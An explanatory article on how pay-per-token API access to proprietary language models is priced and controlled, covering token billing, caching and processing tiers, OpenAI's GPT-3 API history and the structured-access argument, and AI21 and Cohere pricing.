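# Pay-per-token API access to proprietary language models: who sells it, how it is priced and what it means for safety

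## How paid API access works and how a bill is calculated

With pay-per-token API access, a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic sells the use of a language model but keeps the model on its own servers, or on those of a cloud company it works with. Customers' software sends text to the model over the internet, the model generates a reply, and the developer charges for both the text sent and the reply, according to their length. The typical customer is a company or programmer building the model into another product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service line.

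An application programming interface (API) is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. Here the program receiving the requests runs a language model. The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. A proprietary, or closed, model is one whose weights the developer does not release for download.

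Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. In English, a token averages about four characters, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratios can be quite different in other languages. Two models may also split the same sentence differently, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more for the same job.

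### The path of a request

A customer opens an account and receives an API key, a secret string sent with every request that identifies the account to charge. The key also determines which models the customer can use. At OpenAI, each key belongs to a project inside an organization, and OpenAI warns that a model visible in a customer's dashboard may be unavailable to a particular key.

The provider then checks the request against a rate limit, a cap on how much an account may send in a given time. Requests over the limit get an error message instead of an answer. For GPT-6 Astra, which predates OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 line, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 5,000 requests and one million tokens per minute for the lowest paid tier, and 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens for the highest. An organization moves up automatically as it buys more credit. Anthropic caps input and output tokens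 separately, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. OpenAI says its limits help prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers.

Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account checks that a provider places around a model to limit misuse. They can act before, during or after the model generates an answer. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a classifier that sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the customer sees none of an answer that fails them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* can delay or withhold answers even where OpenAI has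 not found a violation.

An API provider often knows only its direct customer, so a company with a million users looks like one account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a stable code for each end user, so that it can block one person and leave the rest of the company's service running. If a customer has not done this, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organization's access over suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Cloud partners can add their own filters. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on Azure, screens both prompts and answers by default and lets customers adjust the settings.

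After accepting a request, OpenAI's servers add hidden instructions to the customer's text and run the model. They return the answer with a count of the tokens used, and OpenAI charges the customer's account for them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts and answers, though approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

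The customer chooses the model, writes the input, can cap the length of the output and can pay for more speed. The provider controls nearly everything else, including the model itself, which it can alter or withdraw while the customer's software stays the same. OpenAI's API therefore returns a "system fingerprint", whose value changes when OpenAI changes its configuration, so that programmers know answers may differ.

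### Where API access sits among the release options

This degree of control is the main difference between an API and a download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable access, and fully open.

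At the closed end, a developer uses a model only internally. In a staged release, the developer gives outsiders access in steps, for instance to a few testers and then to a wider group. This is a schedule, so a developer can combine it with any of the other forms. With hosted access, people type to the model through an app or website and get only the functions the developer has built into it. An API gives programmers much more freedom, because their own software can send thousands of requests and they can use the answers however they like. The weights still stay with the provider.

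With downloadable access, or open weights, users get their own copy of the model's weights. The developer can attach a licence to the download but cannot switch off the copies, and any filter that ran on its servers no longer applies. A fully open release also includes the source code and training data. A hosting company can download open weights and charge per token for running them, so a per-token price does not prove that a model is proprietary.

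The safety argument for API release is that the provider keeps some control over the model afterwards. Researchers call this approach structured access, which means giving people controlled use of a system without giving them the system itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the provider can still enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access. It also points out that the developer makes all these decisions about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead.

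An API can also offer more than one level of access. OpenAI's November 2026 price list includes GPT-6 Cyber, which the company sells only through its "Trusted Access" programme. This is vetted access, in which customers face fewer restrictions once the provider has approved their identity and purpose.

### The bill

The basic formula is short:

**bill = the sum, over all token types, of (number of tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × (rate per million tokens)**

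Input tokens are those the customer sends, and output tokens are those the model generates. Providers charge a lower rate for cached input, which they have already processed and stored. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working towards its answer. OpenAI bills them as output even though the customer cannot read them.

Suppose a law firm uses GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model in November 2026, to ask about a long contract. The contract and standing instructions take up 80,000 tokens, which OpenAI has stored from an earlier request. The firm adds 20,000 tokens of new material, and the model generates 5,000 tokens. The bill below uses the standard rates that OpenAI listed on 21 November 2026.

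| Token type | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $8.00 | $0.160 |
| Cached input | 80,000 | $0.40 | $0.032 |
| Output | 5,000 | $40.00 | $0.200 |
| Total | 105,000 | | $0.392 |

Without caching, all 100,000 input tokens would cost $8 per million and the bill would be $1.00. With caching, output accounts for about half of the charge, though it is less than 5% of the tokens. Some of that output may be reasoning that the firm can't see. If 4,000 of the 5,000 output tokens were reasoning, the firm would read about 750 words and pay for five times as many. It would also have to trust the provider's count, so researchers have looked for ways to check it.

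Providers differ in which tokens they bill. Cohere, a Canadian company, does not charge for tokens that it adds itself. It reports two totals with each answer, one for all tokens and one for billed tokens. In its example, the model handled 645 output tokens and Cohere billed 248.

The 80,000 cached tokens in the example cost more than the ordinary input rate on the first request, when they were written to the cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary rate to store text for at least 30 minutes, and 2.5 times to store it for at least 12 hours. Each input token is billed at only one rate (fresh, written or cached), so the write price replaces the ordinary price rather than adding to it. With a 30-minute write, the law firm's first request would have cost $1.16, including $0.80 to store the contract. Caching saves the firm money by the second request, and ten requests (one write and nine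 reads) cost about $4.69, against $10.00 without caching.

The discount on stored text matters because a model accessed through an API does not itself retain earlier messages, so a long conversation normally means processing the whole history again at every turn. To qualify, the stored text must be at least 1,024 tokens long for recent models and come at the start of the input. It must also match exactly, so even a changing timestamp in the first line is enough to lose the discount.

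The $0.392 bill assumes that the firm has told OpenAI to leave the 20,000 fresh tokens out of the cache. Unless the customer marks where the cached part ends, OpenAI normally stores everything up to the latest message. The fresh tokens would then count as a cache write at $10 per million, and the bill would be $0.432.

The price of a request can jump when the input is very long. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and multiplies the output rate by 1.5 once the input passes 272,000 tokens, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. At the model's standard input rate of $10 per million tokens, 272,000 uncached input tokens cost $2.72, while 273,000 cost $5.46.

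### Why output costs more and cached input costs less

The hardware processes input and output differently. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of the energy that input tokens use, describes two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input in parallel, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. At each step, the chips must reload the model's weights and the stored intermediate results for the text so far, so they spend most of the time moving data rather than calculating.

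A rough calculation shows what this costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses an Nvidia H100 chip that reads 3.3 terabytes of memory per second and rents for $2 an hour, so a dollar buys about 5,900 terabytes of reading. To generate a million tokens for one customer from a hypothetical model with 60 gigabytes of weights, the chip reads the weights a million times. That is 60,000 terabytes, which costs about $10. If the chip generates text for 50 customers at once, it uses each reading of the weights for all of them, and the cost drops to about 20 cents per million tokens. These figures leave out the cost of the arithmetic and of the stored intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text. Providers therefore have a strong reason to group requests, though decode is still the less efficient phase even when they do.

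*Inference economics of language models* estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output. OpenAI charges a fifth as much for input as for output on GPT-6.2 Astra and, on the rate card it gives some business customers, an eighth as much on the older GPT-5.3. Hardware therefore explains why input is cheaper, but probably not the full size of the gap. According to the paper, fixed rates can also only approximate an ideal price, because that price depends on how long customers' requests are and how they divide between input and output.

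Cached input is cheap because the provider has already done the prefill. The cache stores the intermediate results, called key-value states, and the model continues from them. The provider still has to store these states and read them for each new output token, so the price is unlikely to fall to zero. Cached input is priced at 5% of the ordinary input rate on GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% on most of OpenAI's other recent models.

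### Paying for speed, patience or place

The same model has several prices depending on when and where the provider runs it. OpenAI's November 2026 list implies these bills for the law firm's request:

| Processing option | Multiple of standard rate | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, within 24 hours | 0.5 | $0.196 |
| Background, 8-hour window | 0.6 | $0.235 |
| Background, 2-hour window | 0.7 | $0.274 |
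| Standard | 1 | $0.392 |
| Regional processing | 1.1 | $0.431 |
| Fast | 2 | $0.784 |
| Ultrafast, through 28 February 2027 | 3 | $1.176 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 6 | $2.352 |

Batch suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as sorting a large archive. The customer uploads a file of up to 50,000 requests and collects the results later. OpenAI's *Batch API* lists separate, higher rate limits as well as the discount. If the 24 hours run out, OpenAI cancels the unfinished requests and charges only for the completed ones. The price is probably low because flexible work can run when the chips would otherwise be idle.

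Fast mode is for products where a person is waiting for the response. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but OpenAI does not guarantee a response time for GPT-6 Astra. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate for them.

The regional surcharge pays for keeping data in a particular place. Customers with legal duties about where their data goes can have OpenAI store their content and run the model within the United States or Europe, or, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. In several other places, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, OpenAI offers local storage but may process the text elsewhere. Billing records and other account data can leave the region in all of these cases.

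### Subscriptions, reserved capacity and fees per call

With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed amount for an allowance, and the provider rather than the customer carries the risk of heavy use. The provider can still measure that use in tokens. On OpenAI's business plans, fast mode costs twice the standard rate in dollars but uses up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI has also moved some large customers of ChatGPT, its chat product, from charges per message to charges per token, so apps and APIs differ less clearly in billing than in access.

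Reserved capacity is for companies that need their requests accepted at busy times. OpenAI sells it in dollars per minute, according to its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. A company that reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 worth in one minute pays the extra $0.75 at normal rates. It still pays for the whole reservation in minutes when it uses less. Reserving $2 a minute around the clock for 30 days costs $86,400 before any discount and would cover about five of the law firm's requests each minute. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI sells blocks of tokens per minute for at least 30 days at a time, according to its *Scale Tier for API Customers*. eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* reported that OpenAI has also offered much larger amounts, upward of a billion tokens per minute, on a first-come, first-served basis.

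Tools add charges that the basic formula leaves out. In November 2026, a web search through OpenAI's API cost one cent per call, and the customer also paid the input price for the text it returned. If that text ran to 8,000 tokens, processing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost another 6.4 cents. OpenAI also charges by the gigabyte per day for stored files, by the session for computers on which a model can run code, and by the minute for live voice.

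### Who sells proprietary models by the token

The dates below refer to the provider's own page.

- **OpenAI** (21 November 2026): the GPT-6.2, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 models, among others.
- **Google** (December 2025): the Gemini models. Google's *Understand and count tokens* bases the cost of a call partly on input and output tokens.
- **Anthropic** (undated): the Claude models, through an API that meters input and output tokens separately.
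- **Cohere** (23 November 2026): the Command models, with separate prices for input and output. Cohere is a borderline entry, because it has moved away from keeping its models closed.

Other companies also sold closed models this way in 2025, including xAI (Grok 4), Mistral (Medium 3) and Amazon (Nova). Meta's Llama models from that year were not closed, because Meta published their weights. Companies often change which models they offer, so these 2025 examples may not match what the four companies were selling in December 2026.

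## OpenAI's GPT-3 API: the first large model released as a paid service

In June 2020, OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API but did not release the weights. Seven months earlier, it had published the full weights of GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI changed its approach partly because of its difficulties with the GPT-2 release and partly because it needed money.

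### GPT-2 and release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. At first OpenAI published only a small version, with 117 million weights.

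In May 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights and called its approach staged release. The developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest, and people study the effects of each before the next is released. Selected researchers got the larger versions early. OpenAI published a model about half the full size in August and the full model in November.

Early research gave OpenAI mixed evidence on whether to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size model 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. But a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, a US graduate school, found that extremists could train GPT-2 further on their own material to generate propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, reporting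 "no strong evidence of misuse", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Once people had their own copies, OpenAI could only search the internet for signs of how they were using them.

Other developers were also catching up, and holding back a model could delay access only until they built their own. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found that outsiders had overtaken the staged release with their own versions within four to seven months.

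### Why OpenAI chose an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computing to train. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that staff first built the API in early 2020 so that more colleagues could experiment with the model. They soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. The employee also said that showing OpenAI could make money helped its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

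In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights:

1. Revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. An API would bring them within reach of smaller ones.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse. It found it hard to predict what people would do with the models, so it preferred to start with narrow access and widen it, which it could not do with a download.

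The second reason is a good argument for offering an API, but not for keeping the weights private. OpenAI could have sold access to most customers and also published the weights for the few who had the hardware. Only the first and third reasons require the company to keep control of the model, so that it can cut off customers who don't pay and those who use the model for spam.

### The first controls

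OpenAI first released the API in a private beta, a trial open only to approved customers. VentureBeat reported that access was free for the first two months and that companies such as Quizlet and Reddit had tried the API before launch. OpenAI said it would end access for customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause).

Before a customer could launch a product built on GPT-3, it had to pass a production review. OpenAI asked:

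- whether it currently supported that kind of use
- how open-ended the application was
- how risky it was
- how the customer planned to deal with misuse
- who the end users would be

The question about open-endedness mattered a lot because an application that lets people generate large amounts of any text is easy to misuse, and one that simply passes requests through to GPT-3 would make the other controls pointless. OpenAI therefore favoured products that limited length or topic, filtered the output, or had a person check the results.

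Reviewers could ask for changes, such as requiring users to log in. After launch, OpenAI staff sometimes got test accounts from the developer and tried to misuse the product. They could also check automatically whether developers were keeping some of their promises. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot that should answer only mathematics questions. The developer puts each question into a template with sample answers, including a polite refusal to name a presidential candidate, and OpenAI can check that every request includes the template.

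Researchers could apply to a separate academic programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants but had admitted very few, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. One early result, from the Middlebury centre that had studied GPT-2, was *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), which examined how extremists might use the new model.

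### The argument for structured access

Shevlane turned this arrangement into a general argument for structured access, which starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that people can copy and share, but they also do useful work when run on the right computer. An API provider lets people use the tool without giving them the file, whereas someone who publishes the weights hands over both.

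A developer can't publish a language model with the dangerous part removed, because the same ability writes a company's newsletter and a fraudster's email. Facts can be separated in this way. For example, a sniffer dog tells the police whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that tended to produce offensive replies, and published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Anyone who could replace that code had the whole model, while everyone else could do nothing with it.

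The developer also cannot recall published weights, and the first recipients can pass them on to people the developer would never have chosen. Shevlane therefore concludes that developers should control how their models are used, which they can do much better when the models run on their own servers.

| Power | API provider | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Vets customers, refuses some applications and caps requests | Can choose the first recipients and attach a licence |
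| Observe | Scans prompts and answers, and can ask about products before launch | Looks for traces of use in public |
| Change | Can alter the rules, the filters or the model for everyone | Can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Revoke | Can close an account or withdraw a capability | Cannot recall copies |

These powers let the developer decide on each use separately instead of making one decision about the whole model. It can allow a tool that extracts keywords, ban a spam generator and look more closely at a product that writes social media posts. Staged release was much cruder because the smaller GPT-2 models were worse at nearly everything, including the harmless uses.

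The API also helps with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often learn what a technology does to society only when it is too late to reverse it. A provider sees some of the effects sooner and can still change course. Shevlane adds in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that outsiders can study a model through an API before copies have spread around the world.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, shows how API access let OpenAI respond to misuse. In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. The game's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request. Players complained about their privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had watched closely for political content but had not expected this kind of misuse. The filter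 was clumsy, but OpenAI was able to demand one. If the makers had been running their own copy of GPT-3, OpenAI could not have seen the stories or cut off access to the model.

### What the argument depends on

OpenAI's controls mattered only if people couldn't easily get a similar model without them, so the controls depended on any rival with a comparable model restricting access too. Cohere and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, soon sold similar models under similar rules, and in 2022 the three companies published joint principles for deploying language models.

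At first, the cost of training kept everyone else out. One OpenAI employee called this barrier "tiny" and expected it to last a year at best, but it lasted about two. In February 2022, when Shevlane was writing, the research group EleutherAI had just published a model with 20 billion weights, but nobody had published one as large as GPT-3. That July, an international research project called BigScience released BLOOM, which had 176 billion. BLOOM's size didn't guarantee that it was as good as GPT-3, but it gave determined users a serious alternative if they had the hardware to run it. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI put the cost of running a model of GPT-3's size at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so for most people an API remained the only practical choice.

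A customer might also copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI set usage quotas and, by default, showed only the five most likely next tokens at each step, since a fuller list would make better training data. An OpenAI employee thought only the largest customers could collect enough answers to be a threat.

The provider also has to recognise misuse. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no account, so a PhD student ran his prompts for him. For about two weeks he posted roughly one self-help article a day, with very little editing, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, without OpenAI intervening. The articles looked harmless. The deception lay in posting them under a human name, and OpenAI could not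 monitor where the text went. The same problem applies to fake reviews or propaganda, where each piece of text may look ordinary.

An API protects the model but not the ideas behind it. OpenAI's research papers had shown that a familiar design improved greatly with more data and computing, and several groups, including some in China, then built similar models. Leahy thought that nearly all the harm from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out. Shevlane accepts that OpenAI had no control over this, but still considers the API a stronger tool than anything before it. I think Shevlane is right about direct misuse of GPT-3, but that this view has little bearing on the race to build its successors.

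### The objections

Critics worried that an API concentrates power in the company that runs it. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged the applications and could change its mind. Shevlane's first reply is that governments can regulate this power, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. A regulator can build on the distinction a company already enforces between permitted and forbidden uses, but can do little about thousands of private copies.

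Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Each person who downloads it is free to use it but has no say in how others use it. People who already have authority may benefit most, since an employee, for example, can't put the boss under workplace surveillance.

These replies show that structured access could be accountable, but in 2020 nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to overrule its decisions. Shevlane suggested giving these decisions to a neutral third party. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because banning a use it had previously allowed would hurt its paying customers.

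The objection that withholding models slows research goes back to GPT-2. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that researchers make fast progress because they can build on each other's models and check each other's claims. Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against fake text, because people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs once everyone knew about Photoshop. This argument is reasonable for deception but weaker for spam or harassment, which can do harm even when the victim knows a machine wrote the message.

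Most universities could not have run GPT-3 even with its weights, so their researchers might have gained little from a release. The API let them test the model for bias and truthfulness. OpenAI later let customers train customised versions on its servers and see some of the model's internal representations of text. Researchers still couldn't inspect the weights, and they depended on OpenAI for access, which limited the questions they could study.

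Other critics suspected that OpenAI was presenting a business decision as caution. VentureBeat noted that some had already called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. OpenAI was open about the commercial motive, listing revenue first among its reasons. Microsoft soon obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). In the same article, Bakz Awan, who made videos about GPT-3, takes the opposite view, that OpenAI had deliberately held back its growth and given up money by keeping eager customers waiting.

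Both views can be partly true. An API serves both profit and safety, so we can't tell from OpenAI's choice of an API which mattered more. OpenAI's actions when a safety control slowed sales, as production review did, are better evidence.

### Prices from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 on 1 October 2020, selling tokens in monthly bundles. Synced (2020) and The Next Web reported the plan after the independent researcher Gwern Branwen posted it on Reddit. A free trial lasted for three months or 100,000 tokens, whichever came first. The $100 monthly plan included two million tokens and charged 8 cents for each extra thousand, while the $400 plan included ten million. Large customers negotiated their own terms.

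Bundles made light use expensive. A customer who paid $100 and used only 500,000 tokens paid 20 cents per thousand, four times the rate for someone who used the whole bundle. OpenAI later began charging only for the tokens a customer used, at the same rate for input and output.

| Date | Model or plan | Price per 1,000 tokens | Price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | GPT-3, $100 bundle, fully used | $0.05 | $50 |
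| October 2020 | GPT-3, $400 bundle, fully used | $0.04 | $40 |
| Until 31 August 2022 | Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model | $0.06 | $60 |
| From 1 September 2022 | Davinci | $0.02 | $20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.002 | $2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, standard version | $0.03 input, $0.06 output | $30 input, $60 output |

The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* gives both Davinci prices, and an archived copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) confirms the lower one. Shevlane gives a price of 2 cents per 1,000 tokens for February 2022, before the cut, but also says that a dollar bought very roughly 10,000 words. A dollar buys about 12,500 words at 6 cents per 1,000 tokens and about 37,500 at 2 cents, so 6 cents fits that estimate better.

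OpenAI attributed the 2022 cut to more efficient models, but competition probably also played a part. Eteria, a service that still had a waiting list, was offering BLOOM for 4 cents per thousand tokens, a third less than Davinci, before OpenAI cut its price to half of Eteria's.

The next price cut was larger, with GPT-3.5 Turbo costing a tenth as much as OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models. According to *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI had reduced the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December 2022 and was passing the savings on. Customised models stayed expensive. In March 2023, OpenAI charged 12 cents per thousand tokens to use a customer's own version of Davinci, six times the ordinary rate (OpenAI, 2023).

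OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month and, for the first time, charged separate rates for input and output. Output cost twice as much per token, so a customer who sent long documents and wanted short answers paid less than one who did the reverse with the same total number of tokens. The new leading model also brought prices back up, with output costing as much per token as Davinci's had before the 2022 cut. Older abilities kept getting cheaper. By May 2026, OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the replacement for the original GPT-3 base model, cost $2 per million tokens for input or output, a thirtieth of Davinci's old price.

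### How the controls loosened

The business grew quickly. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the model was generating 4.5 billion words a day. That is about six billion tokens, which would have cost customers $240,000 a day at 4 cents per thousand tokens. OpenAI probably earned much less, because it also offered smaller models and free trials. Its employees could not read that much text, and one told Shevlane that the company wanted technology to do 95% of the monitoring.

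At first, OpenAI made its rules more detailed. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In March it added detailed requirements for applications that it judged case by case.

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up immediately. It credited progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It also published a list of forbidden content, which included political campaigning. The list covered all adult material because OpenAI's systems could not reliably tell acceptable adult content from harmful content. Developers still needed approval before launching a product.

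OpenAI dropped that requirement a year later, in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. From 9 November, they no longer had to register them. A customer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and with less friction for developers. In March 2023, OpenAI listed the end of review among the improvements it had made in response to customer feedback.

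In 2021 OpenAI was reluctant to approve open-ended chatbots, but the March 2023 announcement promoted one called My AI, which paying Snapchat users could customise and ask for recommendations or a haiku.

OpenAI later brought back some checks, mostly on customers' identities. It asks for a phone number before it issues an account's first API key. In April 2025, Rimjhim Singh reported in Business Standard that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use some of OpenAI's most advanced models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* could also require business records and information about the organisation's intended use of the models. An ID check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but it would not have caught Porr, whose helper had a legitimate account.

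OpenAI vets customers for its cybersecurity models, and since 20 November 2026 it has again required companies to get permission before giving others direct access to its models. This requirement addresses the old worry about products that just pass requests through. A company that uses OpenAI's models to power features of its own product does not need the kind of approval that every GPT-3 product needed in 2020.

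### Did production review stop misuse?

OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that its review of applications prevented misuse. The fullest account of the early years, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), reports that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It does not report how many of them OpenAI caught through review and how many through monitoring, how many applications reviewers refused, or how often approved applications later broke the rules.

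The account shows that OpenAI had partly prepared for the wrong problems. It had concentrated on political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. This supports Shevlane's point about learning from use. It also suggests a weakness in production review, since reviewers can ask only about dangers they have thought of.

OpenAI reported testing one early control, a limit on the length of GPT-3's answers that it had set because it feared long misleading articles. When it allowed longer text in a pilot study, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules, and it came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

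The evidence for monitoring and revocation is better. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. That is an advantage of keeping the weights private, but OpenAI did not say there how much damage the hackers would otherwise have done, or whether they switched to another model. The case also involves models that OpenAI released after it had abolished production review.

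When OpenAI ended application review in November 2022, it could have measured what review had achieved by comparing how often new applications broke its rules before and after the change. It said that monitoring would work better, but published no such comparison with the announcement.

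## AI21 Labs and Cohere: two early sellers that moved away from closed models

AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, and Cohere, in Toronto, began selling access to large language models through APIs within two years of OpenAI, and at first also kept the weights private. Both later published weights. AI21 stopped developing language models in May 2026, while Cohere was growing quickly, mostly with customers that run its models on their own systems.

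### Jurassic-1 and its larger tokens

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 in 2017. In August 2021 the company released two language models, together called Jurassic-1, through a developer platform named AI21 Studio. The larger, J1-Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and the smaller had about 7.5 billion. Customers could also train their own version on as few as 50 to 100 examples, and AI21 would host it.

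According to AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, anyone could sign up and use the model immediately. OpenAI kept its waiting list for another three months, so developers still on it could go to AI21 instead.

In the white paper *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues at AI21 compared their model with GPT-3 on ten standard tests of reading, knowledge and common sense, without showing either model any worked examples. Both averaged 66.7%. The researchers tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid API, whose documentation did not give the sizes of the models on sale, so they had to guess each model's size from its scores.

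AI21 charged by the token, like OpenAI, but its tokens were longer on average. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it uses. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while AI21's Jurassic-1 had about 256,000, including whole phrases such as "bank accounts" and "National Public Radio". GPT-3 used 0.227 tokens per byte (roughly one character) of English text, and Jurassic-1 used 0.163, or 28% fewer.

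A customer comparing the two price lists therefore had to convert between them:

**equal-cost price at AI21 = OpenAI's price × (GPT-3 tokens per byte ÷ Jurassic-1 tokens per byte)**

The answer depends on the text. The table below applies the white paper's measurements to Davinci's early price of 6 cents per thousand tokens.

| Type of text | GPT-3 tokens per byte | Jurassic-1 tokens per byte | Equal-cost price per 1,000 Jurassic-1 tokens |
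|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.253 | 0.172 | 8.8 cents |
| Wikipedia | 0.223 | 0.171 | 7.8 cents |
| Computer code | 0.405 | 0.322 | 7.5 cents |
| English average | 0.227 | 0.163 | 8.4 cents |

At 8 cents, for example, AI21 would have been cheaper than OpenAI for a publisher and more expensive for a programmer. Neither the launch post nor the white paper gave an actual price.

The larger vocabulary also saved AI21 computing time, because the model had fewer tokens to process. Lieber and colleagues estimated that it made processing up to 1.4 times as fast, or nearly 1.8 times as fast when combined with their other design changes.

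The white paper left much of the safety work to customers. It warned that the model repeated biases from its training text, such as linking doctors with "he" and nurses with "she". It strongly recommended that users write prompts carefully and filter suspect results, and promised to build better methods into the models as those methods matured.

In March 2023, AI21 Labs released Jurassic-2 along with five narrower APIs for jobs such as summarising an article, correcting grammar or rewriting a paragraph. Customers could now buy these ready-made functions individually instead of working out how to get them from a general model.

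### How Cohere charged

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. One of them, its chief executive Aidan Gomez, had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Hacklines' *Applying massive language models in the real world with Cohere*, a post by an early employee, describes two kinds of model that the company sold through its API: models like GPT-3 that generated text, and models like Google's BERT that turned text into numbers that software could use to search or sort it.

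The second kind often produces little or no text, so Cohere needed other units besides output tokens. Cohere used several on its 2024 price list:

| Product | What it does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Generates text | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens |
| Command R | Generates text more cheaply | $0.50 per million input tokens, $1.50 per million output tokens |
| Embed 3 | Turns text into numbers for search | $0.10 per million tokens |
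| Classify (existing customers only) | Sorts text into categories | $0.05 per 1,000 classifications |
| Rerank 3 | Sorts search results by relevance | $2 per 1,000 searches |

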